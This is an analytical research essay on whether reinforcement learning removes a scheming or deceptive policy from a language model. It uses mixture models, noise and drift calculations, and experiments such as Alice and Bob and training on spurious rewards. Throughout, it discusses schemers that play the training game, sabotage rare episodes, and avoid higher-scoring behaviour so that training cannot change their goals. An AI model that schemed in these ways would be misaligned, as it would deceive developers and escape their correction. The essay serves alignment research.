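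Developers can try to close the reward gap between honesty and playing the training game by employing more careful evaluators or penalising the lies they discover. Either change reduces how often dishonesty earns more reward than honesty, or how much more it earns. But Cotra argues that honesty can tie with playing the training game only if training contains no situation where the model could realise that dishonesty would earn more. Even if the two tied, Cotra thinks that playing the training game would be the more likely result, but doesn't defend this claim in the essay.

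This last step depends on the model being able to game training without losing any reward. If it sometimes has to write extra tokens to work out what its evaluators want, and the developers penalize length, an honest policy could score slightly higher. The argument is also weaker where a program can check the result, such as whether a number is the right answer to a mathematics problem, because the model can't gain reward by appealing to an evaluator's mistaken beliefs. The program's checks can still be incomplete, as when a test suite covers only a few cases.

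Some people have told Cotra that honesty may be an especially natural or simple strategy, so training would keep it even if gaming earned somewhat more. That would require either training slack or a bias in training that favours honesty for other reasons. Cotra replies that it would be dangerous to bet on gradient descent falling short in the way that suits its developers. Relying on slack has another problem, because enough slack to protect an honest policy with a deficit of 0.02 would also protect a schemer with a deficit of 0.0001.

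### How much a schemer saves with a simpler goal

Extra reasoning puts a schemer at a disadvantage in training, but if training favours simpler models, a simpler goal could give it a slight advantage. So many goals would lead to scheming that training could settle on one of the simplest. Carlsmith makes two estimates of how much simpler the goal could be.

His first calculation estimates the space needed to represent a concept such as honesty. He assumes that a model with a trillion parameters, or weights, uses at most 1% of them for concepts of this complexity and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal took up just one parameter would save at most 999,999, or roughly 0.0001% of the model.

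Even this probably overestimates the saving, because the schemer also needs to understand honesty and know what its developers want in order to pretend to want it. The saving would then come only from how the model selects one of its existing concepts as its goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a model with 2^50 (about a million billion) concepts, each with a label. An average label needs no more than 50 bits. If each bit takes one parameter, a schemer with a simpler label saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

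He estimated that deciding to game training takes 0.1% of computation, a thousand times his more generous figure of 0.0001% of parameters for what a simpler goal saves. On this basis, he guesses that a schemer loses more from the extra reasoning than it gains from its simpler goal. But the two percentages measure different things, and it isn't clear how to convert either into reward. Fifty spare parameters raise the score only if the model can use them to do better, and ten steps of scheming lower it only if the model would otherwise have used those steps for the task.

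Slack therefore weakens both arguments. A training run that doesn't respond to the loss of 0.1% of computation may not respond to a saving of 0.0001% of parameters either. Carlsmith thinks other influences could easily outweigh both effects, such as how much room developers give the model for written reasoning or how early they stop training. He says that one's estimate of how likely scheming is would then depend on what one believed before considering either argument.

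Simplicity and speed could also matter without affecting reward, if training has a built-in preference for simple or fast models. Slack in reward wouldn't necessarily weaken such a preference. In the formula Elliott and colleagues derived, for example, dividing both the difference in complexity and the difference in reward by ten doesn't change how many episodes pass before the learner gives up the simpler policy. However, Carlsmith's parameter counts can't be used directly in that formula, because it measures complexity differently.

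## How reinforcement learning removes a lower-scoring policy

Training pushes against a deceptive policy whether it earns 0.01 or 0.0001 less reward per episode than the best policy. How quickly the policy disappears depends on the size of this deficit and on how often the model follows the policy. Once the model rarely follows it, training can become very slow at removing it.

### A mixture with adjustable shares

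The idealised mixture of fixed policies that Barzdukas and colleagues analyse makes it possible to calculate the speed. If policy i has share wᵢ and gives answer y to prompt x with probability πᵢ(y|x), the whole model gives that answer with probability

π(y|x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y|x).

Each share depends on an adjustable number ηᵢ, called a logit, through the softmax function:

wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ).

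The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. Language models use it to turn their raw scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities.

Let rᵢ be the average reward of policy i on the training prompts, and R the average reward of the whole mixture. Training adjusts the logits in the direction that increases R fastest, using exact averages and no random samples. The logits then change at the rate

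dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − R),

where t is the learning rate (the size of each step) multiplied by the number of steps. A policy gains if it scores above the model's current average and loses if it scores below. The share wᵢ appears in the formula because the model learns from a policy only when it follows it.

Proposition 2.1 of the paper guarantees that the share of every lower-scoring policy in this mixture approaches zero as training continues, but it doesn't give a time by which the share must be small. Developers stop a run after a finite number of steps, so they need to know how far the share has fallen by then.

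### The case of two policies

When there are only two policies, the equation for the logits gives the rate at which training removes the lower-scoring one. Suppose the model follows a deceptive policy a fraction p of the time and an honest one otherwise, and the deceptive policy earns Δ less reward on average. The model's average reward is then pΔ below the honest policy's and (1 − p)Δ above the deceptive policy's.

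Multiplying each difference by the policy's share gives the same number, p(1 − p)Δ. The honest logit rises at this rate and the deceptive logit falls at it, so the gap between them changes twice as fast. That gap is the log-odds of the deceptive policy, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A small change in the log-odds changes p itself by p(1 − p) times as much, and so

dp/dt = −2Δp²(1 − p)².

When p is small, (1 − p)² is close to 1 and the solution approaches

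p ≈ 1/(2Δt).

At this stage, halving the share requires doubling the total training so far. When the deficit is 0.01, p takes about 5,400 units of t to fall from 0.5 to 0.01.

The ordinary gradient measures the size of a step by how far the logits move. The natural gradient, another form of gradient ascent, measures it by how much the model's output probabilities change. Under the natural gradient, the log-odds decrease at a constant rate Δ, so the ratio p/(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, as exp(−Δt), and the same fall takes a t of only about 460.

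With a deficit of 0.01, the two rules compare as follows:

| Fall in the deceptive share | t under the ordinary gradient | t under the natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 10% | 660 | 220 |
| 10% to 1% | 4,700 | 240 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 45,000 | 230 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 450,000 | 230 |

Each tenfold reduction in the lower-scoring policy's probability takes about as long as the previous one under the natural gradient, but about ten times as long as the previous one under the ordinary gradient.

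The slowdown occurs because a rare policy seldom produces an answer. At p = 0.01, only one answer in a hundred is deceptive, so training has few chances to make such answers less likely. Training also hardly reinforces the other ninety-nine, which are honest, because they largely determine the average score and so score only 0.0001 above it. As a result, the log-odds fall about 25 times more slowly than at p = 0.5. The share itself falls about 640 times more slowly, because a given fall in the log-odds also removes fewer percentage points when the share is already small.

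Late in training, the deceptive policy lowers the model's average reward by pΔ, or about 1/(2t), whatever the deficit, because a policy with a smaller deficit survives at a larger share. At t = 100,000, for example, the share is about 0.05% for a deficit of 0.01 and about 0.5% for a deficit of 0.001. The average reward is almost the same for both models, so a developer who watched only the reward couldn't tell that one behaves deceptively ten times as often as the other.

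These formulas also give the smallest deficit that a run of length t can remove. If "removed" means the policy's share has fallen from 50% to 1%, that deficit is about 54/t under the ordinary gradient and 4.6/t under the natural gradient. For t = 10,000, these are 0.0054 and 0.00046 respectively. Neither run would remove the schemer that sabotages one episode in 10,000, which has a deficit of 0.0001. Removing it would take a run of length about 540,000 under the ordinary gradient or 46,000 under the natural gradient.

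Here t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of training steps, so at a learning rate of 0.1, a t of 5,400 means 54,000 steps. Those are steps on two logits alone. One update to a neural network changes many token probabilities at once, and how far it moves the choice between two policies depends on the network. The ratios between values of t are therefore more informative than the values themselves. A deficit one-tenth the size takes ten times as long to act, and removing the last traces of a policy takes far longer than removing most of it. The second ratio depends on which gradient the training approximates, and standard policy-gradient methods estimate the ordinary one.

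### When the deceptive policy has a head start

The equation for two policies is symmetrical. If the deceptive policy starts at 99%, bringing it down to 50% takes another 5,400, the same as the fall from 50% to 1%. The honest policy is rare at first, so training seldom gets an honest answer to reinforce.

A third policy can make this worse. Proposition 2.1 gives a first indication of this, because its result for ties favours the more common policy. Suppose a deceptive policy starts with a 50% share, an honest policy with the same score starts with 30%, and a lower-scoring policy starts with the remaining 20%. The natural gradient divides the share lost by the weakest policy between the other two in proportion to their starting shares, so they reach about 62% and 37% when the weakest is down to 1%. Under the ordinary gradient, they reach about 78% and 21%. Both score above the average while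 the weakest policy remains, but the deceptive policy is more common and so produces more of the successful answers, which makes its logit rise faster.

The same thing can happen when the common policy scores slightly lower than the rare one. For example, suppose a deceptive policy passes 79% of programming tasks and starts at 50%, an honest policy passes 80% and starts at 5%, and a clumsy policy passes only 20% and starts at 45%. By the time the clumsy policy has fallen to 1%, at about t = 100, the deceptive policy has risen to about 98%. The honest policy has fallen to about 1%, even though it has the highest score. It keeps falling for some time, because even a very small remaining share of the clumsy policy helps the deceptive policy more than one extra percentage point of reward helps the honest one.

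In the limit, training still converges to the honest policy, as the proposition requires. But which of two high-scoring policies is more common may depend more on early training, when the model is still losing obviously bad behaviour, than on the small difference between their scores. Early training would favour whichever policy was already more common, so it would help a schemer only if scheming was already more common than honesty.

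### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues also checked whether a real language model changes as the mixture predicts. To build the mixture, they trained Gemma 3 1B to imitate Alice and Bob, the policies that each answer questions with one label and refuse those with the other. They wrote both policies' responses to 375 questions under both labels, which gave 1,500 examples. Every response began with the policy's name. After this training, the model called itself Alice about half the time and Bob the other half.

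Reinforcement learning then used 480 prompts, all with the label A. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the name. Over five random seeds, the probability of Alice rose to almost 1, and average accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%. The original Gemma model scored 65.1% on these questions before any of this training, so reinforcement learning apparently restored an ability the model already had by making it act as Alice more often.

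If the share of Alice doubles, accuracy on A questions should roughly double too, but it rose by only about half. The researchers traced this to measuring accuracy with the model always choosing its most probable token, which turned a slight preference for one name into a firm choice. In preliminary runs that drew tokens at random, as in training, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60, as expected from the mixture.

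The pattern held in three other models, including the much larger Gemma 3 27B. It also held in a mixture of twenty policies, each of which answered questions with any of three labels and refused questions with any of the other three. After training on 4,800 prompts labelled A, D or F, the model almost always followed the one policy that answered all three.

So a language model can behave much like a mixture whose shares respond to reward, but the gap in reward between Alice and Bob was very large. Bob refuses every A question and earns nothing, while Alice is right about 60% of the time, so his deficit is about 0.6. By the formula for two policies, the share of a policy with that deficit falls from 50% to 1% sixty times faster than it would with a deficit of 0.01. The competition among the twenty policies was closer, but the nearest rivals answered questions with two of the three trained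 labels, which implies a deficit of about 0.2, still twenty times the deficit in the coding example. A test of small deficits could use the same method with a Bob who refuses only one A question in sixty, which would give him a deficit of about 0.01.

The experiment with years offers a rough check on ties. One policy answers questions up to 2025 and another up to 2026, so both do equally well on questions from 2025. The first was three times as common as the second in the examples that the model imitated. After reinforcement learning on 2025 questions, the model followed the first policy 81% of the time and the second at most 19%, so the ratio had grown to more than four to one. The proposition predicts a change in this direction, but a single ratio is weak evidence, and the model may not have copied the proportions in its examples exactly.

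### Prompts where the reward barely varies

The ordinary gradient nearly vanishes when one policy is very rare because almost every answer then earns about the same. The effect is more general. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that reinforcement learning has little to act on for any prompt where the model's answers earn nearly equal rewards, even if all those rewards are poor. For rewards between −1 and 1, their theorem states that

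size of the gradient for a prompt ≤ 6 L γ s^(2/3).

Here s is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's answers to that prompt, and L is the length of an answer in tokens. The factor γ measures how strongly the model's token scores can change when its weights change. If s falls by a factor of 1,000 and the rest stays the same, the upper limit on the gradient falls by a factor of 100.

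How this limit affects a deceptive policy depends on how the policy loses reward. Suppose a schemer always gives the right answer but loses 0.0005 to a length penalty, while the honest policy always earns the full reward of 1. If the model follows each policy half the time, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.00025. On a prompt where half the answers pass and half fail, it is 0.5, and the limit on the gradient is about 160 times higher. The actual gradient from the length penalty could be smaller still, since the theorem gives only an upper bound. Rare sabotage may lose the same reward on average, but the loss falls on a few prompts, where the gradient can be large if the model sometimes follows each policy.

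The theorem does not predict a small gradient for the coding policies that pass 80% and 79% of tasks, because every answer either passes or fails and so rewards vary a great deal. But if the two policies have equal shares, the difference between them accounts for about one part in 6,500 of the variance in reward. The rest comes from variation within each policy. Most of the gradient therefore goes towards whatever else separates passing answers from failing ones. The exact average gradient still includes a small part that concerns deception, but a finite sample of episodes can easily hide it.

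Razin and colleagues explain that Adam, the optimiser developers normally use for this kind of training, doesn't solve the problem of small gradients. Adam rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients, but it does this for a whole batch of prompts at once, so a prompt with little variation in reward still contributes almost nothing compared with the others in its batch. The researchers used Adam in their experiments and still found the harm. They also prove a version of the theorem for Proximal Policy Optimization, whose gradient matches the ordinary one at the start of each round of updates and usually stays close to it.

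Three of the seven datasets in the benchmark contained many prompts where the rewards were low and hardly varied. Reinforcement learning did little to improve the answers to those prompts. Raising the learning rate, changing the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) and adding a bonus for varied output all failed to solve the problem.

A short phase of imitation learning beforehand worked better. On some datasets, imitation on 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it achieved after imitation on all of them. The examples show the model better answers that it would hardly ever have produced itself, and reinforcement learning can then make those answers more common.

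These experiments concern answers that were far from the best possible, so they don't directly test small deficits. But a similar remedy applies to the case of two policies. If a deceptive policy has a deficit of 0.01 and a share of 99%, reinforcement learning needs a t of about 5,400 to reduce that share to 50%. If developers first use imitation to raise the honest policy's share from 1% to 10%, reinforcement learning needs a t of about 660 to reach 50%.

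### Behaviour that the model never tries

When the honest policy's share is exactly zero, the equation gives no change, however large the deceptive policy's deficit. The alignment researcher Alex Turner has used this kind of limit to object to arguments that predict what a trained model will be like from what training "selects for". In his example, a gunsmith who understands natural selection but knows little biology concludes that evolution will eventually arm wolves with sniper rifles, because armed wolves would have an enormous advantage over other wolves. They would have that advantage, but no sequence of mutations leads to a wolf with a rifle, so there is never one for selection to favour.

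Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) applies similar reasoning to reinforcement learning. He argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded behaviour. A computation that never ran can't have been strengthened, so it doesn't follow that the trained model wants reward.

In the discussion below the essay, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, defends the argument from selection. If one model achieves a lower loss (the quantity that training reduces) than another, he thinks that is a strong initial reason, and a mechanistic one, to expect gradient descent to find the better model. He grants that gradient descent can get stuck before it reaches the best solution, but thinks anyone who claims to know where it will get stuck must argue for that separately. He points to GPT-3, an early large language model, which came to process the meanings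 of words although it must have started from something cruder.

Turner answers that a lower loss explains why an outcome should happen, but not the steps that cause it. He adds that GPT-3's pretraining shows the model the correct next token even if the model would never have produced it, while reinforcement learning scores only what the model does.

When a policy-gradient method acts on a mixture, the formula implies that a higher score causes a policy to spread, as Christiano holds, but at a speed that depends on its current share. A policy with a share of zero does not spread at all. Turner's objection is therefore strongest against claims that training will produce some behaviour the model has never shown. He accepts that selection arguments work better where a trait already varies among the candidates. The claim that training removes a deceptive policy meets this condition if the model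 sometimes behaves honestly on the same prompts. The wolf analogy fits poorly in that case, but it fits well if the model always schemes.

Treating a model as a mixture of fixed policies is a simplification. Christiano suggests that it may be more precise to think of selection acting on small fragments of policies. A real model's scheming can be a little shorter in one answer than in another, and training can reinforce the shorter version even if the model has never produced a fully honest answer. Training can therefore improve behaviour gradually, which the mixture leaves out, but the result need not be honesty. Training could instead make the scheming more efficient, so that the schemer loses less reward and there is less pressure on it to stop scheming.

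A capable model might also influence what it tries. Turner describes an agent that has been trained to reach raspberries and now faces a maze containing a blueberry that gives a hundred times as much reward. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would change what it wants, it can stay out of the maze, so training never rewards it for eating the blueberry. Jacob Cannell objects in the same discussion that it would be odd for an agent to predict how future rewards will alter it, yet not act on its prediction of the reward itself. The objection is strong against an agent that plans for reward. A schemer values something else, so it could in principle make that choice, although it would have to avoid the higher-scoring behaviour in every episode.

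In another exchange there, Lukas Finnveden argues that a model is less likely to settle on a goal other than reward if it can almost always do slightly better by working out what will earn the highest rating. Steve Byrnes agrees that this is true if other things are equal, but says they may not be. For instance, regularisation could favour one policy even though another has consistently earned slightly more reward.

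With two policies, a constant push of this kind changes the outcome as well as the speed. Suppose something unrelated to reward raises the log-odds of the deceptive policy by 0.0002 per unit of t, and the two policies start out equally common. With a deficit of 0.01, the deceptive share falls to about 1% and stays there however long training continues. With a deficit of 0.001, it stops falling at about 11%. With a deficit of 0.0001, the push is stronger than the pressure from reward from the start, so the deceptive policy takes over.

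## How noise can hide a small reward difference

The equations for two policies use each policy's exact average reward. A real training run has only a finite number of graded answers, and in a small sample the policy with the higher average can easily score lower. If the honest policy passes 80% of tasks and the deceptive one 79%, and each produces 100 answers, the deceptive policy gets more passes about 40% of the time. When that happens, training on the sample would push towards deception.

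### Random and systematic error

Some of this noise comes from the answers, since the same policy may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The choice of prompts adds more. If the deceptive policy is better at geometry and worse at algebra, a batch with too much geometry will favour it. Grading mistakes also add noise.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, separates random errors from systematic ones. Random errors depend only on whether the answer is right or wrong, while systematic errors depend on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword.

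Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of answers. The honest policy's pass rate falls from 80% to 74%, and the deceptive policy's from 79% to 73.2%. The gap shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.8, but the honest policy still scores higher, and training can respond to that difference with enough episodes.

Now suppose the grader's only mistake is to accept a tenth of the deceptive policy's failures. That policy's pass rate rises to 81.1%, which is higher than the honest policy's. More episodes would make training more certain to favour the deceptive policy. The rest of the calculation therefore concerns random noise.

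### How many episodes it takes

A simple rule of thumb estimates how many episodes training needs before a deficit stands out from the noise. Take a model with two policies, and let each episode change the log-odds of the deceptive policy in proportion to

(r − b)(I − p).

Here r is the episode's reward and b is the baseline, the model's average reward. The indicator I is 1 if the model followed the deceptive policy in that episode and 0 if it followed the honest one, and p is the deceptive policy's share. A successful deceptive answer or a failed honest one raises the deceptive policy's log-odds.

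On average, this quantity is −p(1 − p)Δ, which is the push against the deceptive policy. Its standard deviation is about σ√(p(1 − p)), which is far larger when Δ is small. Over N episodes, the pushes add up to Np(1 − p)Δ. The random parts partly cancel, so their typical total, the random drift, grows only with the square root of N and comes to σ√(Np(1 − p)). The push overtakes the drift when the two are equal, at

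N = σ² / (Δ² p(1 − p)).

A pass/fail reward is noisiest when the model passes half of its tasks, which gives σ² = 0.25. The rule then gives these numbers of episodes:

| Deficit (Δ) | Deceptive share of 50% | Deceptive share of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 25 million |
| 0.0001 | 100 million | 2.5 billion |

With noise, a reward deficit one-tenth the size requires a hundred times as many episodes, whereas without noise it would require only ten times as much training. A smaller share also increases the number of episodes required, with or without noise.

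After the N episodes listed in the table, the push is only as large as the typical drift, so about 16% of runs would still have moved in the wrong direction. With four times as many episodes, the share falls to about 2%.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with a batch size of 128 and a group size of 16. If a batch means 128 prompts with 16 answers each, every step uses 2,048 episodes. With a deficit of 0.01, the push would then overtake the drift after about 5 steps at a share of 50%, and after about 120 steps at a share of 1%. With a deficit of 0.001 and a share of 1%, it would take about 12,000 steps.

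The rule assumes that episodes are independent, but answers to the same prompt may not be, because a grader that mishandles one may mishandle others. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found a correlation of 0.53 between a grader's failures on eight answers to the same prompt, although the prompt's difficulty may explain part of that. The rule also assumes that p stays roughly constant, so it works best for a small change in the share. It gives the point at which the direction of training becomes fairly reliable, which may come long before the deceptive policy is rare.

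### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Rewards vary partly because some prompts are harder than others. Suppose a model passes 90% of the time on half of its prompts and 10% on the other half. Its overall pass rate is 50%, so σ² is 0.25. With one baseline for all prompts, either policy would get a large advantage just because the prompt was easy.

A baseline for each prompt removes this part of the noise and leaves only the variance between answers to the same prompt, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. For a deficit of 0.01 and a share of 50%, the number of episodes falls from 10,000 to 3,600.

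GRPO's group average serves as such a baseline. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), another policy-gradient method, uses the average of the other answers in the group instead. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues give its advantage for answer i, in a group of k, as

rᵢ − (average reward of the other k − 1 answers).

With eight answers, the baseline is an average of only seven rewards, so it is noisy too. This noise raises the number of episodes from 3,600 to about 4,100, which is still less than half of the original number.

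The comparison can't remove the randomness of individual answers or correct for a batch whose prompts happen to suit one policy. It also gives no information about deception when every answer in a group follows the same policy. At a deceptive share of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no deceptive answer. The advantages in such a group add up to zero, so they have no net effect on the balance between the two policies. The factor p(1 − p) in the rule already accounts for this.

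### Large steps and early luck

The learning rate doesn't appear in the rule because it multiplies the push and the drift equally. But it affects how much noise accumulates by the time the push has had a given effect.

Suppose the two policies start equally common, the deficit is 0.01, σ² is 0.25 and each step uses one episode. Over a training length of t = 200 (the learning rate times the number of steps), the push lowers the deceptive policy's log-odds by about 1. Without noise, its share would fall to about 27%. With a learning rate of 0.1, the run takes 2,000 steps and the typical drift is about 2.2, enough to move the share from 50% to 10% or 90%. Roughly a third of these runs would end with the deceptive policy more common than at the start. With a learning rate of 0.001, the run takes 200,000 steps, the typical drift is about 0.22, and almost every run ends with the deceptive policy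 less common than at the start. Averaging 100 episodes in each step reduces the drift as much as dividing the learning rate by 100.

Bad luck can also last. If training continued indefinitely at a learning rate η, the chance that noise would at some point carry the deceptive share from 50% to 99% is roughly

exp(−4.6Δ / (ησ²)),

where 4.6 is the log-odds of a 99% share. This comes to about 16% for a learning rate of 0.1 and one in a hundred million for 0.01. From 99%, the share would return only slowly, as in the earlier case of a head start.

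Mathematicians study this problem as a bandit, a repeated choice among options whose rewards vary at random. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves a limit on the total reward that a policy-gradient method loses by not always choosing the best option. The proof requires a learning rate no larger than about

Δ²min / (Δmax log n),

where Δmin and Δmax are the smallest and largest deficits and n is the number of rounds. With only two options, both deficits are Δ, so the limit is about Δ / log n, and a deficit one-tenth the size requires a learning rate about one-tenth as high. If a much worse third option raises Δmax, the limit is stricter. Lattimore calls the requirement disappointing.

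The condition is sufficient for the guarantee, but learning may still work without it. *Small steps no more* (2025) shows that the method eventually converges at any constant learning rate. In its example with four options and a gap of 0.15, an older proof allowed a learning rate of only about 0.00007, yet all ten runs converged quickly at rates of 1 and 10. At still higher rates, a run could settle on one option early, after which the updates became very small and progress stalled.

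In 2026, Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result, published simulations of the effect of luck early in training. In the first, a model chose among three options. Two earned the same high reward and were equally likely at the start, while the third earned less. If training had used exact averages, the two good options would have stayed equally likely. Geodesic instead trained on random samples with RLOO, and runs with small batches and large steps ended with very different mixtures of the two. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced these differences.

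The first few samples mattered most. When one good option happened to appear more often in an early batch, training reinforced it more, which made it more likely to appear in the next batch. The two-policy rule leaves out this source of drift because it counts only the variation in reward within each policy. Here, a poor third option lowered the average reward, which gave extra credit to whichever good option the model sampled.

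Geodesic also simulated options with unequal rewards. A faithful policy solved 80% of tasks, and a policy that cheated the grader always got the reward. When training used exact averages and cheating started out rare enough, the model learned the faithful policy first and moved to cheating only if training went on long enough. With small batches and large steps, some runs from the same start sampled cheating early and learned it straight away.

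The faithful policy's deficit here was 0.2, twenty times the gap in the coding example, and chance could still determine which policy the model learned during the run. However, the simulated model had only three options and one task. Geodesic says the simulations don't prove that language models behave this way, and suggests studying how real runs from the same starting point diverge.

### Nearly neutral mutations

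Population genetics has a theory of the same problem. A harmful mutation lowers its carriers' average number of offspring, but in a small population some carriers have more offspring than others by luck, which can make the mutation more or less common. Biologists call these random changes in frequency genetic drift. Motoo Kimura developed the theory that drift governs the fate of mutations with no effect on fitness, and in 1973 Tomoko Ohta extended it to slightly harmful mutations.

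A mutation behaves as nearly neutral when its cost is small compared with 1/(2Nₑ). The effective population size, Nₑ, is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift as the real one. Let each copy of the mutation reduce the expected number of offspring by a fraction s. In a standard approximation due to Kimura, the chance that it spreads to the whole population, relative to that of a mutation with no effect, is

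4Nₑs / (exp(4Nₑs) − 1).

For example, a mutation with a fitness disadvantage of 0.0001 leaves one offspring fewer in every 10,000. With an effective population of 1,000, the threshold 1/(2Nₑ) is 0.0005, five times that disadvantage, and the mutation is about 81% as likely to spread to everyone as a harmless one. With an effective population of 10,000, the figure falls to about 7%, and with 100,000 it is practically zero.

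Michael Lynch used the same reasoning to explain why organisms still make errors when they copy their DNA. Most mutations are harmful, so selection favours more accurate copying, but each further improvement brings a smaller benefit. Eventually the benefit is too small to overcome drift, a limit Lynch calls the drift barrier. Drift is weaker in species with larger effective populations, so they should have lower mutation rates. According to *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*, mutation rates fall roughly in inverse proportion to effective population size, across a thousandfold range of sizes. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* cautions that it is less clear whether the theory explains differences among mammals, whose effective population sizes vary much less.

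In the two-policy model, the learning rate times σ² plays much the same role as 1/(2Nₑ) in population genetics. A reward deficit well below that product has little effect on which policy wins. Larger batches weaken drift, as larger populations do.

But the analogy fails in several ways. Drift can eliminate a gene variant, and selection can't bring it back without a new mutation. In the softmax model, a policy's share never reaches exactly zero, so later training can still reverse an unlucky start. Developers can also lower the learning rate or use larger batches partway through a run, while a species can't control its population size. A deceptive policy might start out in most of the model's episodes, whereas a new mutation starts as a single copy. An update to a neural network can also change how the model behaves on many tasks at once.

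Carlsmith draws a looser comparison. He thinks evolution has left humans "quite a bit of 'slack'", since people could plausibly do much better than they do at passing on their genes. Much longer selection, he says, might produce creatures that pursue this more actively. But a large shortfall, in people or in models, is weak evidence that selection can't act on small differences. People may fall short because their environment has changed faster than their genes. The evidence on mutation rates fits the comparison better, because it concerns slightly harmful variants that selection has had many chances to remove.

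### Training on random rewards

If a coin toss determines the reward, every policy has the same average reward, so no policy has a deficit. Any change in the model must come from chance or from bias in the training method. Oertell and colleagues point out that the expected policy gradient is zero in this case, so accuracy averaged over many runs should not change.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. Random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Uninformative rewards often failed to help other model families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2.

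Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which in their analysis can amplify behaviour that the model already favours, even when the reward carries no information. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its reasoning as computer code without running it, and its accuracy is higher when it does. During training with uninformative rewards, the frequency of this code reasoning rose from 65% to over 90%.

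Oertell and colleagues also attribute the effect to shortcuts such as clipping and normalisation, but doubt that it reliably improves a model. They trained the same model on random rewards with four methods. Accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, which closely follow the true gradient or the natural gradient, but changed considerably under Proximal Policy Optimization and GRPO. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another. In a separate test with two equally good options, GRPO tended to favour the one that was more likely at the start.

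Chen and colleagues argue that clipping is too weak to explain the gains. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its contribution to the update was at least 17 times smaller than the unclipped part. Accuracy often rose when they turned clipping off and could fall when they left it on. Without clipping, a distilled Llama model also improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its training became unstable. They attribute the gains to a strong model giving fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its accuracy moved like a random walk.

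A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic. Correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards led to unstable training with little or no gain, and inverted rewards made its performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards make the Qwen model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

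Memorised problems can't explain everything, however. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of OLMo-2, saved at different points before its fine-tuning, on synthetic arithmetic problems. One version started at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards over eight runs. Four of those runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and accounted for most of the gain. Across twelve versions saved during the same stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

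Mao and colleagues tested Chen and colleagues' explanation by training two versions of OLMo-2 on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the answers came from the later version, that version gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the answers came from the earlier version, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6 points. The number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both versions, so it can't explain the difference between them. Mao and colleagues suggest that the later version had abilities it didn't yet use reliably, and that even random updates could sometimes bring them out.

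Although the cause remains unsettled, runs from the same starting point can end with very different results even when no policy has a deficit, as would happen under drift. Under GRPO, a model may also move towards behaviour it already produces often, without any difference in reward. This bias would help a deceptive policy that was already common, and more episodes wouldn't average it out. These experiments measured accuracy and habits such as code reasoning, so they don't show whether drift or bias would outweigh a deficit of 0.001.

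### Graders that make mistakes

Random errors by the grader are easier to add to the episode-count rule. Let FP be the fraction of wrong answers that the grader accepts and FN the fraction of correct answers that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi explain that random errors multiply the reward signal by

J = 1 − FP − FN.

For pass/fail tasks, grader errors change the deficit from Δ to JΔ, so the number of episodes needed to detect it grows as 1/J². If the grader errs 10% of the time in each direction, J is 0.8. At a pass rate of 50%, detecting a deficit of 0.01 then takes about 15,600 episodes instead of 10,000. If the grader errs 40% of the time in each direction, J is 0.2 and detection takes 250,000 episodes. If J is 0, the reward carries no information about which policy is better, and if J is negative, training favours the worse policy.

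In some experiments in the survey, models tolerated a great deal of random error. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although J was still 0.4. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, whereas reversing 10% of individual answers lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7.

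In these experiments, the model had to learn the difference between right and wrong answers, which is the largest gap a pass/fail reward can have. A model may still learn that difference even when noise completely hides a reward deficit of 0.01.

Systematic errors had very different effects in a study by Egashira and colleagues, which the survey also covers. They trained models on arithmetic with a grader that wrongly accepted certain answers. When the word "python" triggered the mistake, accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

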